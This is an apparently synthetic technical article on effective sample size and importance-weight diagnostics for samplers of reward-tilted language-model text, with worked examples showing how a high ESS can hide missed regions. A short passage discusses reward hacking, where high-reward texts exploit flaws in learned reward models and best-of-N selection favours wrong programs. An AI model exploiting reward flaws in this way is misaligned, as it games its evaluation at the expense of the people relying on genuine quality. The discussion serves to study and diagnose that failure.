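# Effective sample size and importance-weight diagnostics for samplers of reward-tilted text

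## Reward-tilted text and the weights that correct a sampler

A language model gives every possible text a probability, and it writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its users often want something other than a typical text. They want one that parses, or solves the problem, or pleases a human judge, and they express this as a reward, a function r that takes a finished text x and returns a number. A reward-tilted distribution combines the two. Let p0(x) be the probability of x under the original model, the base model. The tilted distribution, or target, is

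σ(x) = p0(x) · exp(β r(x)) / Z.

The tilt strength β sets how much the reward counts. At β = 0 the target is the base model, and as β grows, probability moves towards the highest-scoring texts. With β = 2, a text that scores one point higher than another text equally likely under the base model becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the other. The partition function Z is the sum of p0(x)·exp(β r(x)) over all texts, which equals the average of exp(β r(x)) over draws from the base model. Dividing each term by Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

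Hard constraints fit the same form, with a reward factor of 1 for texts that satisfy the constraint and 0 for the rest. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) used such factors to make small models write dialogue turns that contain a chosen English construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. This method raised a half-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58% to as much as 98% without further training.

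The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. Training on human feedback usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(q‖p0) is the average of log(q(x)/p0(x)) over draws from q. The objective is then

E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) · KL(q‖p0),

and σ is the distribution that maximises it. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves this in a few lines. Substituting the definition of σ gives

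KL(q‖σ) = KL(q‖p0) − β E_q[r(x)] + log Z.

Since log Z does not depend on q, maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖σ), which reaches its minimum of zero only when q = σ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes the same identification and treats the base model as a prior that the reward updates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the objective as the idealised one behind reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. Sampling exactly from σ would therefore produce the same distribution of text as perfectly successful training, without changing the model's weights.

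Drawing from σ is hard because the reward depends on the whole text, while the model generates text from left to right. Suppose the base model opens its reply with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and that exp(β r(x)) averages 1 over the completions of A and 9 over the completions of B. The two openings are then equally likely under the target, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. But finding those two averages requires averaging over every completion, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 continuations of 100 tokens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the target non-causal because the correct probability of the next token depends on the rewards of texts the model has not yet generated.

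### Importance weights

Importance sampling avoids the problem by drawing from the wrong distribution and correcting afterwards. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, trace the method to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate how often nuclear particles penetrate a shield. The user picks a proposal q that is easy to draw from, which may be the base model, the same model with a prompt, or a fine-tuned version. Each draw x then carries the importance weight

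w(x) = p0(x) · exp(β r(x)) / q(x).

We can compute every term on the right-hand side for a finished text, and Z does not appear. When the base model is the proposal, the weight reduces to exp(β r(x)).

The self-normalised estimate of the average of a quantity f under the target is Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ), computed from N draws. If f is 1 on some region, meaning a set of texts that count as one kind of answer, and 0 elsewhere, this estimates the region's target probability. The estimate is biased at finite N because its denominator is also an estimate, but the bias vanishes as N grows. The mean weight, Σ w(xᵢ)/N, is an unbiased estimate of Z at any N. In the ideal case where q equals σ, every weight equals Z, so the weights have no variance.

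If four draws have weights 10, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate of Z is the mean weight, 3.25. The normalised weights are 10/13, or 0.77, for the first draw and 0.077 for each of the others. Any region that contains the first draw but none of the others therefore has an estimated probability of 77%.

Formally, the correction requires only that the proposal q give some probability to every text that has probability under the target. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, point out that a text q can never produce keeps an estimated probability of zero however many draws one takes. Most language models formally meet the requirement, since they give nearly every text some tiny probability. But a text that q produces once in a billion draws will almost certainly be absent from a sample of a thousand, and the weights of the sampled texts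 won't reveal that it is missing.

### Effective sample size

Very unequal weights mean that a few draws dominate every estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ² = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where w̄ᵢ is the normalised weight of draw i. It lies between 1, when one draw holds all the weight, and N, when all the weights are equal. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4²/4 = 4. Weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 13²/103 = 1.64, so the four draws count as fewer than two. The name promises a number of equivalent independent draws from the target, although the formula reaches that meaning only through a series of approximations. An equivalent form, which appears in *Resampling Strategy in Sequential Monte Carlo for Constrained Sampling Problems* (2017), is N divided by one plus the variance of the weights over their squared mean. It makes plain that ESS and the weight variance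 are one diagnostic in two notations. Some users also compute Pareto k, an estimate of how heavy the upper tail of the weights is.

As N grows, the ESS fraction, ESS/N, settles at a value that depends only on the target and the proposal. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, set out the connection. The numerator of ESS/N approaches the squared mean of the weights under q, the denominator approaches their mean square, and the ratio is

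ESS/N → 1 / (1 + χ²(σ‖q)),

where χ²(σ‖q), the chi-squared divergence, is the sum of σ(x)²/q(x) over all texts, minus one. The same quantity governs how many draws one needs. For any f with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. Conversely, when N is far below 1 + χ², there are settings in which some such f almost certainly has a large error.

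A single case puts numbers on this. Take the base model as the proposal and suppose that the rewards of its texts follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. Tilting a Gaussian by exp(β r) leaves its width alone and moves its mean up by βs². Because the weights depend on a text only through its reward, the divergences between σ and p0 are those between the two Gaussians, and the standard formulas give

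ESS/N → exp(−β²s²) and KL(σ‖p0) = β²s²/2.

| βs | KL(σ‖p0), in nats | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | about 8,100 |
| 4 | 8 | about 8.9 million |

The number of draws needed depends on the product βs, so a mild tilt of a widely spread reward can require as many as a strong tilt of a narrowly spread one. At βs = 3, the bound on the squared error guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 for every f in the class with about 3.2 million draws. This is a worst case, and a particular f may need far fewer.

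Suppose a user takes only 100 draws at βs = 3. The mean reward under the target is three standard deviations above the base model's mean, and only about one base-model text in 740 scores that high. There is an 87% chance that none of the 100 draws does, in which case the weighted sample gives zero probability to a set of texts that holds half of the target's probability. Because the ESS is always at least 1, the computed ESS fraction is at least 0.01, about eighty times its large-sample limit. The ESS would still be low enough to warn the user, since the few best draws would dominate the rest, but it would understate the problem.

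### Sequential Monte Carlo

Plain importance sampling uses most of its computation on texts that were unpromising from the first sentence. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also known as particle filtering, reallocates computation before the texts are complete. It keeps N weighted partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps until all of them are finished.

1. Extend. Each particle draws its next token, or next block of tokens, from the proposal.
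2. Reweight. Each particle's weight is multiplied by p0(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far), and by the ratio of a score for the longer partial text to the score for the shorter one. At the final token the true factor exp(β r(x)) replaces the score of the longer text.
3. Resample. The algorithm draws N particles with replacement from the current ones, in proportion to their weights, and then gives them all the same weight.

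The score in the second step may come from hand-written rules, a model that grades partial solutions, or a twist function, which is a learned estimate of the reward factor that the completions will earn. Successive scores cancel along a text, so without resampling each finished particle has exactly the weight w(x) defined earlier. A poor score therefore doesn't change the distribution that SMC approaches as N grows, provided the score is never zero for a partial text with good completions. With few particles, however, a poor score makes the samples much less accurate, because resampling may remove a low-scoring beginning that has good completions.

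Resampling adds random variation, and it reduces diversity because the copies share a history. Most implementations therefore resample only when the ESS falls below a fixed fraction of N, a rule that the 2017 paper on constrained sampling attributes to Liu and Chen (1998). *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) gives N/2 as a common threshold, which is also the default in GenLM Control, the software library that McCurdy and colleagues used. Xefteri and colleagues set the threshold at N/4. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to mathematics and programming problems. After resampling, its algorithm proposes new endings for low-reward duplicates and accepts or rejects each by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a random test designed to leave the target distribution unchanged.

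The ESS thus controls the algorithm as well as describing its output, and the two uses interfere. If four partial texts have the earlier weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1, resampling makes about three copies of the heaviest on average, and in 35% of runs all four new particles are copies of it. Resampling raises the ESS from 1.64 to 4, its maximum, even if only one distinct beginning survives. An ESS computed at the end of a run describes only the weights built up since the last resampling.

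### Two directions of divergence

Whether a sampler has lost part of the target depends on how one measures the distance, because KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(q‖σ), averages log(q/σ) over the sampler's own draws. The forward KL, KL(σ‖q), averages log(σ/q) over draws from the target. Suppose that the target splits its probability equally between two regions, and that the sampler draws correctly within each but enters the second only once in a million draws. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats, a hair below the natural logarithm of 2, and it would rise only to that logarithm if the sampler never entered the second region at all. The forward KL is 6.2 nats and grows without limit as the visits become rarer. (In the Gaussian case with the base model as proposal the two directions happen to agree, at β²s²/2.)

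The training objective described earlier minimises the reverse KL, which penalises a sampler only lightly for neglecting part of the target. The reverse KL is also easier to estimate, since it needs only the sampler's draws and a value for log Z, while the forward KL needs draws from the target, which the user lacks. The chi-squared divergence behind the ESS resembles the forward KL in averaging over the target and penalising neglect heavily. Specifically, 1 + χ²(σ‖q) is the average of σ/q over the target, and the limiting ESS fraction is at most exp(−KL(σ‖q)). With unlimited draws, the ESS would therefore expose a neglected region. In practice, one computes it from a finite set of draws from q, which provides no information about the neglected region until a draw lands there.

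A sampler's user wants a diagnostic because there is usually no correct answer to compare with, since Z is unknown and exact draws from σ are unavailable. Good-looking output is not enough to show that the sampler is working. Xefteri and colleagues asked GPT-2 for sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure, and a better-informed proposal brought the match to about 93 on a 100-point scale, but the sentences became repetitive. How much the lost variety matters depends on the purpose. McCurdy and colleagues keep only the highest-weighted particle, and a language learner who needs one good sentence loses little if the sampler never found the others. Someone searching a model for harmful outputs, one of the uses that Zhao and colleagues have in mind, may miss the outputs they are looking for. Weight statistics are attractive here because they take almost no computation once the weights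 exist. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which samples from models that fill in masked tokens, reports final ESS values between 2.65 and 3.52 with four particles and concludes that the population has not collapsed onto one dominant particle. The values support that conclusion about the weights, but they don't measure whether the four texts differ in any way that matters, or what the target holds elsewhere. Elvira and Martino warn more generally that a low ESS indicates a problem, but a high ESS does not establish that the sampler is working.

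## An exact calculation with two families of answers

A small invented example, which can be worked out by hand, shows how a high ESS can accompany a bad sample. A prompt poses a geometry problem whose good answers fall into two families. Those in family A use coordinates, and those in family B use a classical proof. The target σ gives the families equal probability, σ(A) = σ(B) = 0.5. The proposal q matches the target's relative probabilities within each family, but it samples from A with probability 0.9999 and from B with probability 0.0001.

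Because q matches the target within a family, the ratio σ(x)/q(x) is the same for every text in that family. The weight of a text is Z times this ratio:

- in A, w = Z × 0.5/0.9999, or about 0.50005 Z;
- in B, w = Z × 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000 Z.

A single text from B therefore weighs as much as 9,999 texts from A. The mean weight under q is Z, as it must be, and Z cancels from the limiting ESS fraction:

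ESS/N → 1 / ((0.5)²/0.9999 + (0.5)²/0.0001) ≈ 0.0004.

In the long run it takes 2,500 draws from this proposal to do the work of one draw from the target.

### What 1,000 draws show

Suppose the user takes 1,000 draws. The chance that none lands in B is 0.9999^1000, or 0.905. All the weights are then equal, their variance is zero, and the ESS is 1,000, the highest value possible. If exactly one draw lands in B, we can measure the weights in units of an A weight and get

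ESS = (999 + 9,999)² / (999 + 9,999²) ≈ 1.2.

| Draws in B | Probability | ESS | Mean weight, as a multiple of Z | Estimated share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 1.2 | 5.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.2 | 10.5 | 95% |

Averaged over many runs, the computed ESS fraction is about 0.9, more than 2,000 times its true limit.

The better reading comes from the worse sample because the ESS measures only how unequal the weights in hand are. A sample without B contains no unequal weights. The first text from B is the first evidence that q neglects a family, and that evidence takes the form of one enormous weight. With 10,000 draws the contrast is starker still. There is a 37% chance that no draw lands in B, in which case the ESS is 10,000 and the estimated share of B is zero. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one does. The ESS is then 4, and the estimated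 share of B is 50%, which is exactly right. (The low ESS is still a fair warning, since a single text now stands for the whole of B.)

The mean weight is no safer as a check. With 1,000 draws it is usually about 0.5 Z and occasionally about 5.5 Z or 10.5 Z, but never close to Z. It is still an unbiased estimate of Z because the rare large values offset the usual low one. A user would need to know Z from another source to notice that half of it was missing, since the draws alone don't show this. Xu (2026) proves more generally, in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, that a sampler confined to part of the target estimates Z times the probability of that part.

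About 30,000 draws give a 95% chance of at least one text from B, but a usable estimate requires more. According to Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018), estimating the frequency of an event of probability ε to within 10% takes about 100/ε draws, which here is a million. With a million draws, the ESS would be about 400, and the estimated share of B would typically be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth.

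*MDNS* (2025), a paper on neural samplers for discrete distributions, contains a more extreme version of this example. Its target is split evenly between two points, a and b, but its sampler only produces a, so the ESS fraction is 1 at every sample size. The paper attributes the failure to the sampler giving b zero probability, which violates the formal condition for importance sampling. The two-family proposal satisfies that condition, and its ESS has the correct limit, but nine in ten users who take 1,000 draws will still see an ESS fraction of 1.

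*MDNS* also measured the effect on a grid of sixteen magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. The grid has only 65,536 states, so the target distribution can be computed exactly. At low temperature, the all-up state has 75% of the probability and the all-down state has 11%. One trained sampler had an ESS fraction of 0.93, although its total variation distance from the target was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its estimate of log Z was off by 2.01. If the estimate was too low, as expected when a sampler misses part of the target, the estimated Z was 13% of the true value. This agrees with the total variation distance, which means that the sampler and the target share 13% of their probability. Both figures would fit a sampler whose samples were concentrated around the all-down state.

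*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes an ESS computed from the sampler's own draws, which is insensitive to missing regions, from one computed from target draws, which responds to them. The user usually lacks target draws, but in the two-family example a few would probably reveal B. Each has an even chance of coming from B, where the weight is about 10,000 times larger than in A, so the probability that ten draws all fall in A is 1 in 1,024.

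### A rare region with a very high reward

The proposal above had a rather contrived fault. A base model that serves as its own proposal can fail in the same way without one. Let B now have a base probability of 10⁻⁸, and let βr be 20 points higher in B than in A. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set βr to 0 throughout A. The weights are then 1 in A and e²⁰, or about 4.85 × 10⁸, in B, which gives

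Z ≈ 1 + 10⁻⁸ × 4.85 × 10⁸ = 5.85 and σ(B) = 4.85/5.85 ≈ 0.83.

Family B holds 83% of the target, and 10,000 draws from the base model miss it with probability 99.99%. The user then sees an ESS of 10,000 and a mean weight of exactly 1, and repeating the run almost certainly gives the same figures. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studies training on weighted base-model samples, warns that a steady estimate of Z from draws that all scored badly is "not a target certificate". The paper also proves an inequality for rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, and the same argument works for any region. In this reference's notation, the true ESS fraction is at most p0(B)/σ(B)². The bound here is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one effective sample for every 69 million draws.

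The conclusion doesn't depend on the simplifying assumption of equal weights. If βr had a Gaussian distribution within A with standard deviation 1, the ESS fraction would settle near 0.37 at any practical sample size, just as it would if B did not exist.

Text with a tiny base probability and an enormous reward may be exploiting a flaw in the reward, such as a string that a learned reward model scores highly for no good reason. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that when the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence (recounted in Zhou, 2026, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*). The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, so the theorem describes a possibility rather than the usual case.

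Some reward flaws do appear under mild selection. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined best-of-N selection, which draws N texts from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, using 13 learned reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, answers scoring in the top eighth were correct less often than average, and all six involved a Python programming benchmark. With InternLM2-7B as the reward model, the best-scoring of 32 programs was 17 percentage points less likely to be correct than a program taken at random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that when the reward is imperfect, true quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of such selection methods.

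If B consists of exploits, missing it may be good for the user. The weighted sample then represents the target restricted to ordinary text, and the high ESS is accurate for that restricted target. A small sample protects against exploits. Gui and colleagues prove that a top-scoring region of base probability δ can change the true value of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the range of the true reward. With δ = 10⁻⁸ and N = 10,000, this bound is one ten-thousandth of the range. The protection weakens as N approaches 1/δ, so a user who responds to good diagnostics by drawing more samples may eventually draw exploits too.

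Even under the original objective, the loss is smaller than one might expect from the missing 83%. Shu and colleagues show that the best policy limited to a set S of texts follows the target restricted to S, and that it falls short of the full optimum by (1/β)·log(1/σ(S)). For family A, the shortfall is 1.77/β, while the reward difference between the families is 20/β. The shortfall is much smaller because moving 83% of the probability into B increases the KL penalty by nearly as much as it increases the expected reward.

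The omission can still be harmful. The same numbers could apply to a hard problem that the base model solves once in a hundred million attempts, which is the situation that worries Shu and colleagues. The user would then have missed nearly everything worth finding. The sampled texts have the same weights in both cases, so the user has to know what B contains to tell whether the omission matters.

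### What a bounded weight guarantees

The second example relied on a weight of e²⁰. Where the weights cannot grow so large, an unvisited region cannot hold much of the target. With the base model as proposal, let w_max be the largest value that exp(β r(x)) can take over all texts. Summing the target's probability over a region B gives

σ(B) = Σ p0(x)·exp(β r(x)) / Z ≤ p0(B) · w_max/Z,

where the sum runs over the texts in B.

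The draws give an upper bound on p0(B). If B has base probability p, then N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 5% when p = 3/N. So if the user fixed B in advance and none of the N draws landed in it, p0(B) is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced.

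If the reward is bounded, we can bound w_max/Z without knowing Z. Since Z is an average of exp(β r(x)), it is at least exp(β r_min), so w_max/Z is at most exp(β(r_max − r_min)). Shu and colleagues use an equivalent bound. For a checker that returns 0 or 1, the bound is exp(β).

| β × reward range | Largest possible w_max/Z | Limit on σ(B) after 10,000 draws | Draws needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
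| 2 | 7.4 | 0.2% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 148 | 4.5% | 45,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 89% | 890,000 |
| 20 | 4.85 × 10⁸ | none | 146 billion |

For a mild tilt, the formula therefore gives a useful guarantee without requiring the ESS. At e²⁰, its limit is far above 1, so it rules nothing out.

The bound must come from the definition of the reward, not from the sample. In the second example, the largest observed weight and the mean weight are both 1. Substituting them for w_max and Z would give an upper bound of 0.03% on σ(B), whose true value is 83%. Owen makes a similar point about acceptance–rejection sampling, which turns proposal draws into exact target draws. The method requires that the weights be bounded and that the user know a bound.

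With a prompted or fine-tuned proposal, p0(x)/q(x) may have no useful upper limit even when the reward does. Owen describes a remedy from 1995, the defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share α of the draws from the original distribution, here the base model. Then p0(x) divided by the mixture's probability is at most 1/α, so no weight exceeds exp(β r_max)/α. If we apply the rule of three to the mixture as a whole, setting α to one tenth makes the limits in the table ten times looser for the same total number of draws.

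The rule also assumes independent draws, and the particles of an SMC run are no longer independent once resampling has given them common ancestors. The user also has to name the region before looking at the draws, because "everything that was not drawn" is itself an unvisited region, and for long texts it contains almost all of the base model's probability. The user can name several regions beforehand if the limits are loosened slightly. For 100 regions, replacing 3/N by 7.6/N makes all the limits hold together with 95% confidence. But each limit applies to a single region, and the unvisited regions can hold much more probability in total. Suppose that the base model spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 regions. After 10,000 draws, about 37% of the regions will be unvisited. Each has a base probability of 0.01%, well below the rule's limit of 0.03%, but together they hold about 37%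 of the base model's probability.

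## The effective sample size formula and its variants

The formula 1/Σ w̄ᵢ² approximates a quantity that depends on what the user wants to estimate. Augustine Kong set out that quantity in a technical report in 1992, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994. Let f again be the function to average under the target. A user with N draws from the target would take the plain average of f. A user with N draws from the proposal takes the weighted average. The ideal effective sample size compares the two:

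ESS = N · Var(plain average) / Var(weighted average).

If the weighted average of 1,000 proposal draws has four times the variance of a plain average of 1,000 target draws, it is only as precise as a plain average of 250 target draws. But the user can't compute either variance, because both depend on averages over the target that are usually at least as hard to find as the average of f.

### Five approximations

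Kong's report gives only part of the derivation of the familiar formula from this ratio. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) supplies the rest. Let f̄ be the true average of f under the target, with the weights scaled so that Z = 1 and therefore w(x) = σ(x)/q(x). The derivation has five steps.

1. Treat the weighted average as unbiased, so that its variance stands in for its mean squared error. This discards the bias, which is negligible for large N but can be substantial for small N.
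2. Expand the weighted average, a ratio of two random sums, in a Taylor series (the delta method). Its variance becomes E_σ[w(x)·(f(x) − f̄)²]/N. This discards the higher-order terms, which matter most when a few draws dominate the denominator.
3. Expand again, which replaces the average of the product by the product of the averages, E_σ[w]·Var_σ[f]. This discards any tendency of the weights to be large where f is far from its mean. Var_σ[f] now cancels against the same factor in the plain average, and f disappears.
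4. Use the assumption Z = 1 to write E_σ[w] as E_q[w²] = 1 + Var_q[w], so that the ESS becomes N/(1 + Var_q[w]). Then drop the assumption and write N·Z²/E_q[w²]. This discards the difference between an estimator that knows Z and one that must estimate it, although the two have different variances for most f.
5. Replace Z and E_q[w²] by averages over the sample, which gives 1/Σ w̄ᵢ². This discards everything that the proposal could have produced but did not.

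The derivation in Kong's report ends at N/(1 + Var_q[w]). Kong, Liu and Wong conceded that the term dropped in step 3 is not guaranteed to be small, but they liked the result because it does not contain f. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of step 5 and found only a 2010 blog post by Robert. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula.

In the two-family example, step 5 causes the large error. If f is the indicator of family B, (f − f̄)² is 0.25 for every text, so step 3 is exact, and the first four steps give 0.4 effective draws per 1,000. The ideal ESS, with the mean squared error in the denominator, is about 1.0. The sample averages, however, give an ESS of 1,000 in nine samples out of ten.

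### Where the formula and the ideal part company

Elvira and colleagues tested the formula on a problem with a known answer, estimating the mean of a Gaussian target, so f(x) = x. The target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proposal is the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by d. They varied d from 0 to 3 and took N = 4, 16 or 256 draws. The formula overestimated the ideal ESS throughout, and by more as the shift grew. For large N, Gaussian integrals give a limit of exp(−d²) for the formula's ESS fraction and exp(−d²)/(1 + d²) for the ideal one.

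| Shift d | ESS/N from the formula | Ideal ESS/N | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0037 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.000012 | 10 times |

The discrepancy comes from step 3. The draws with the largest weights lie on the side of the target away from the proposal, where f is far from its mean. The same calculation applies to a base model with Gaussian rewards if d = βs. At βs = 3, the formula's limit is one effective sample per 8,100 draws, but estimating the mean reward under the target takes about 81,000 draws per effective sample.

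With few draws, the formula's minimum value of 1 adds to its error. Take d = 3 and four draws. The weighted average can't be lower than the smallest draw, which lies at 1.97 on average, so its mean squared error is at least 4.37. A single draw from the target has a mean squared error of 1, so the four draws are worth less than 0.23 of a target draw, while the formula gives at least 1. If the weighted average has infinite variance, the ideal ESS is 0. The formula can't return 0, which Elvira and colleagues regard as a major defect. Over texts of limited length, the variance is always finite if the proposal gives every text some probability, but it can be so large that the difference between finite and infinite hardly matters.

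The formula can also understate the ESS, because it cannot exceed N even when a well-chosen proposal gives more accurate estimates than direct sampling. In one of their examples, the target is a mixture of three equal Gaussian components with means −3, 0 and 3. Drawing the same number of samples from each component, instead of choosing components at random, gives an ideal ESS of about 7N for the mean. The target's variance is 7, and the fixed allocation removes the 6 that comes from differences between the components. The formula still gives N because all the weights equal 1.

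A proposal that is too wide has a similar effect. If its mean is correct and its standard deviation is 2, the large-N formula gives 0.66N, but the ideal value is 1.16N. The extra draws in the tails help estimate the mean, although they make the weights less equal.

Even the ideal ESS can be high when an estimate is poor. Suppose that the proposal and the target are the same standard Gaussian, and that the user wants to estimate the probability of a value more than a certain distance from zero. Every weight is 1, so both the ideal ESS and the formula equal N. With 1,000 draws, the typical relative error is 14% for values beyond two standard deviations, 61% beyond three and about 400% beyond four. The ESS only compares the sampler with direct draws from the target, and direct draws give poor estimates of rare events. Estimating the frequency of a rare harmful reply under σ would therefore be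 difficult even with a perfect sampler.

Elvira and colleagues suggest restoring f to the formula by replacing each weight wᵢ with |f(xᵢ)|·wᵢ before normalising. If f is the indicator function of a region, the result is the effective number of draws inside that region. In the Gaussian example, it averages about 2.7 for values beyond three standard deviations, where the ordinary formula gives 1,000. When no draw lands in the region, the modified formula gives 0/0, which is undefined but a more useful warning than an ESS of N. The user must still be able to specify the region to apply the formula this way.

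The formula also doesn't depend on which texts were drawn, so resampling resets the ESS to its maximum even when it leaves only copies of one text.

### The case for computing it anyway

Elvira and Martino warn that a low ESS indicates a problem, and part of the support for this warning doesn't depend on any of the five approximations. Σ w̄ᵢ², which equals 1/ESS, can't exceed the largest normalised weight, so the heaviest draw has at least 1/ESS of the total weight. If the ESS is 1.64, one text has at least 61% of the weight, whatever the user wants to estimate. This check takes almost no computation.

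Elvira and colleagues use the wide Gaussian proposal as a counterexample to the belief that a low ESS always means failure. In this case, the formula understates the ideal ESS by less than a factor of 2 for large N. An error that small rarely explains an ESS of 3 out of 10,000.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) says that omitting f from the formula may introduce substantial error, but considers the result a useful general measure when users may later ask for many different averages. It advises against relying on the formula when Pareto k exceeds 1/2, because the variance of the weights, on which the formula depends, may then be infinite.

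### The variants as one family

Several authors have proposed other summaries of the weights. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, start from the observation that 1/Σ w̄ᵢ² is a measure of distance: the squared Euclidean distance between the normalised weights and N equal weights is 1/ESS − 1/N. Other distances give other formulas. Most of the common ones belong to a family that Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, defined for orders a above 1, and which extends to lower orders:

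ESS_a = (Σ w̄ᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)).

Order 2 gives the usual ESS. As the order a approaches 1, the formula becomes the perplexity of the weights, which is the exponential of their entropy. (This is not the perplexity that measures how well a language model predicts a text.) As a goes to infinity, the formula becomes one over the largest normalised weight, which Huggins and Roy call the ∞-ESS. The table applies the family to the weights 10, 1, 1 and 1.

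| Order a | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of nonzero weights | 4 |
| 1/2 | (Σ √w̄ᵢ)² | 2.92 |
| 1 | exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ log w̄ᵢ), the perplexity | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1/Σ w̄ᵢ², the usual ESS | 1.64 |
| 4 | (Σ w̄ᵢ⁴)^(−1/3) | 1.42 |
| ∞ | 1/max w̄ᵢ | 1.30 |

The value never rises with the order, because higher orders give more influence to the heaviest draws. The choice of order can change whether a particle filter resamples. With a threshold of N/2 = 2, a filter would resample these four particles if it monitored the usual ESS, but not if it monitored perplexity. Martino and colleagues generated weight vectors of length 1,000 uniformly at random and found that the average ratio of effective sample size to N was 0.50 for the usual ESS, 0.66 for perplexity and 0.14 for the reciprocal of the largest weight. They suggest that the 0.50 average may explain the customary threshold of N/2. Because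 the averages differ, a user who changes the measure should also change the threshold.

Huggins and Roy had a specific reason to prefer the ∞-ESS. Keeping the usual ESS above a fraction ζ of N controls the error of averages, which, under regularity conditions, obeys the bounds for a filter with ζN particles that always resamples. But many users of SMC want a single text, drawn from the final particles in proportion to weight, and need its distribution to be close to the target. Huggins and Roy prove that if the ∞-ESS stays above ζN for t steps, the total variation distance from the target is at most

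C·t / (ζN + C·t),

apart from terms of order 1/N². The constant C limits how far the expected later weight of any partial text can exceed the average. With C = 5, ten steps, 1,000 particles and ζ = 1/2, the bound is 0.09.

That guarantee doesn't by itself protect against missing regions, because C covers every possible partial text, including those that no particle has reached. If one rare opening leads to completions with a million times the average weight, C is at least a million and the bound is practically 1, even if the observed ∞-ESS is perfect. The user has to know C from the structure of the problem.

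*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) connects the family to entropy and to measures used in other fields. The logarithm of ESS_a is the Rényi entropy of the weights, a standard generalisation of ordinary entropy. Ecologists use the same formulas, called Hill numbers, to count species while accounting for their abundance, and economists use the reciprocal of the order-2 formula to measure market concentration. The paper lists five conditions for a usable formula. It should not depend on the order of the draws; it should equal N when the weights are equal; it should equal 1 when a single draw has all the weight; it should reach these extremes nowhere else; and it should double when the whole list of weights is duplicated. The last condition excludes some plausible candidates. One formula based on Euclidean distance meets the other four but gives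 1.90, instead of 3, when three of five draws share the weight equally. The whole family meets all five conditions, except for order 0, which fails the fourth.

Martino and Elvira also looked for the order closest to the ideal ESS when estimating a Gaussian mean with 1,000 draws. Order 4 fitted best when they shifted the proposal's mean, and order 7.6 when they made the proposal too narrow. They conclude that orders above 2 may suit practical work better, though the finding covers only those two kinds of mismatch. For a shifted mean and large N, order a gives a fraction of exp(−a·d²/2), which equals the ideal value when a = 2 + 2·log(1 + d²)/d². The matching order is close to 4 for small shifts, but it falls to 3.4 at d = 1 and 2.5 at d = 3. For a proposal that is too wide, the usual ESS is already too low, and raising the order lowers it further.

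### Why equal weights defeat every variant

For any order a > 1, Σ w̄ᵢᵃ is smallest when all the weights are equal, by convexity, and ESS_a is then N. The same holds for perplexity, since entropy is greatest for equal probabilities. Any other diagnostic computed only from the normalised weights has the same limitation. Suppose that one user takes 1,000 exact draws from the target, and another takes 1,000 draws from the two-family proposal and gets only family A. In both samples, every normalised weight is 1/1,000, so any function of the weights has the same value for both. If exact sampling gets the best possible score, the failed sample does too.

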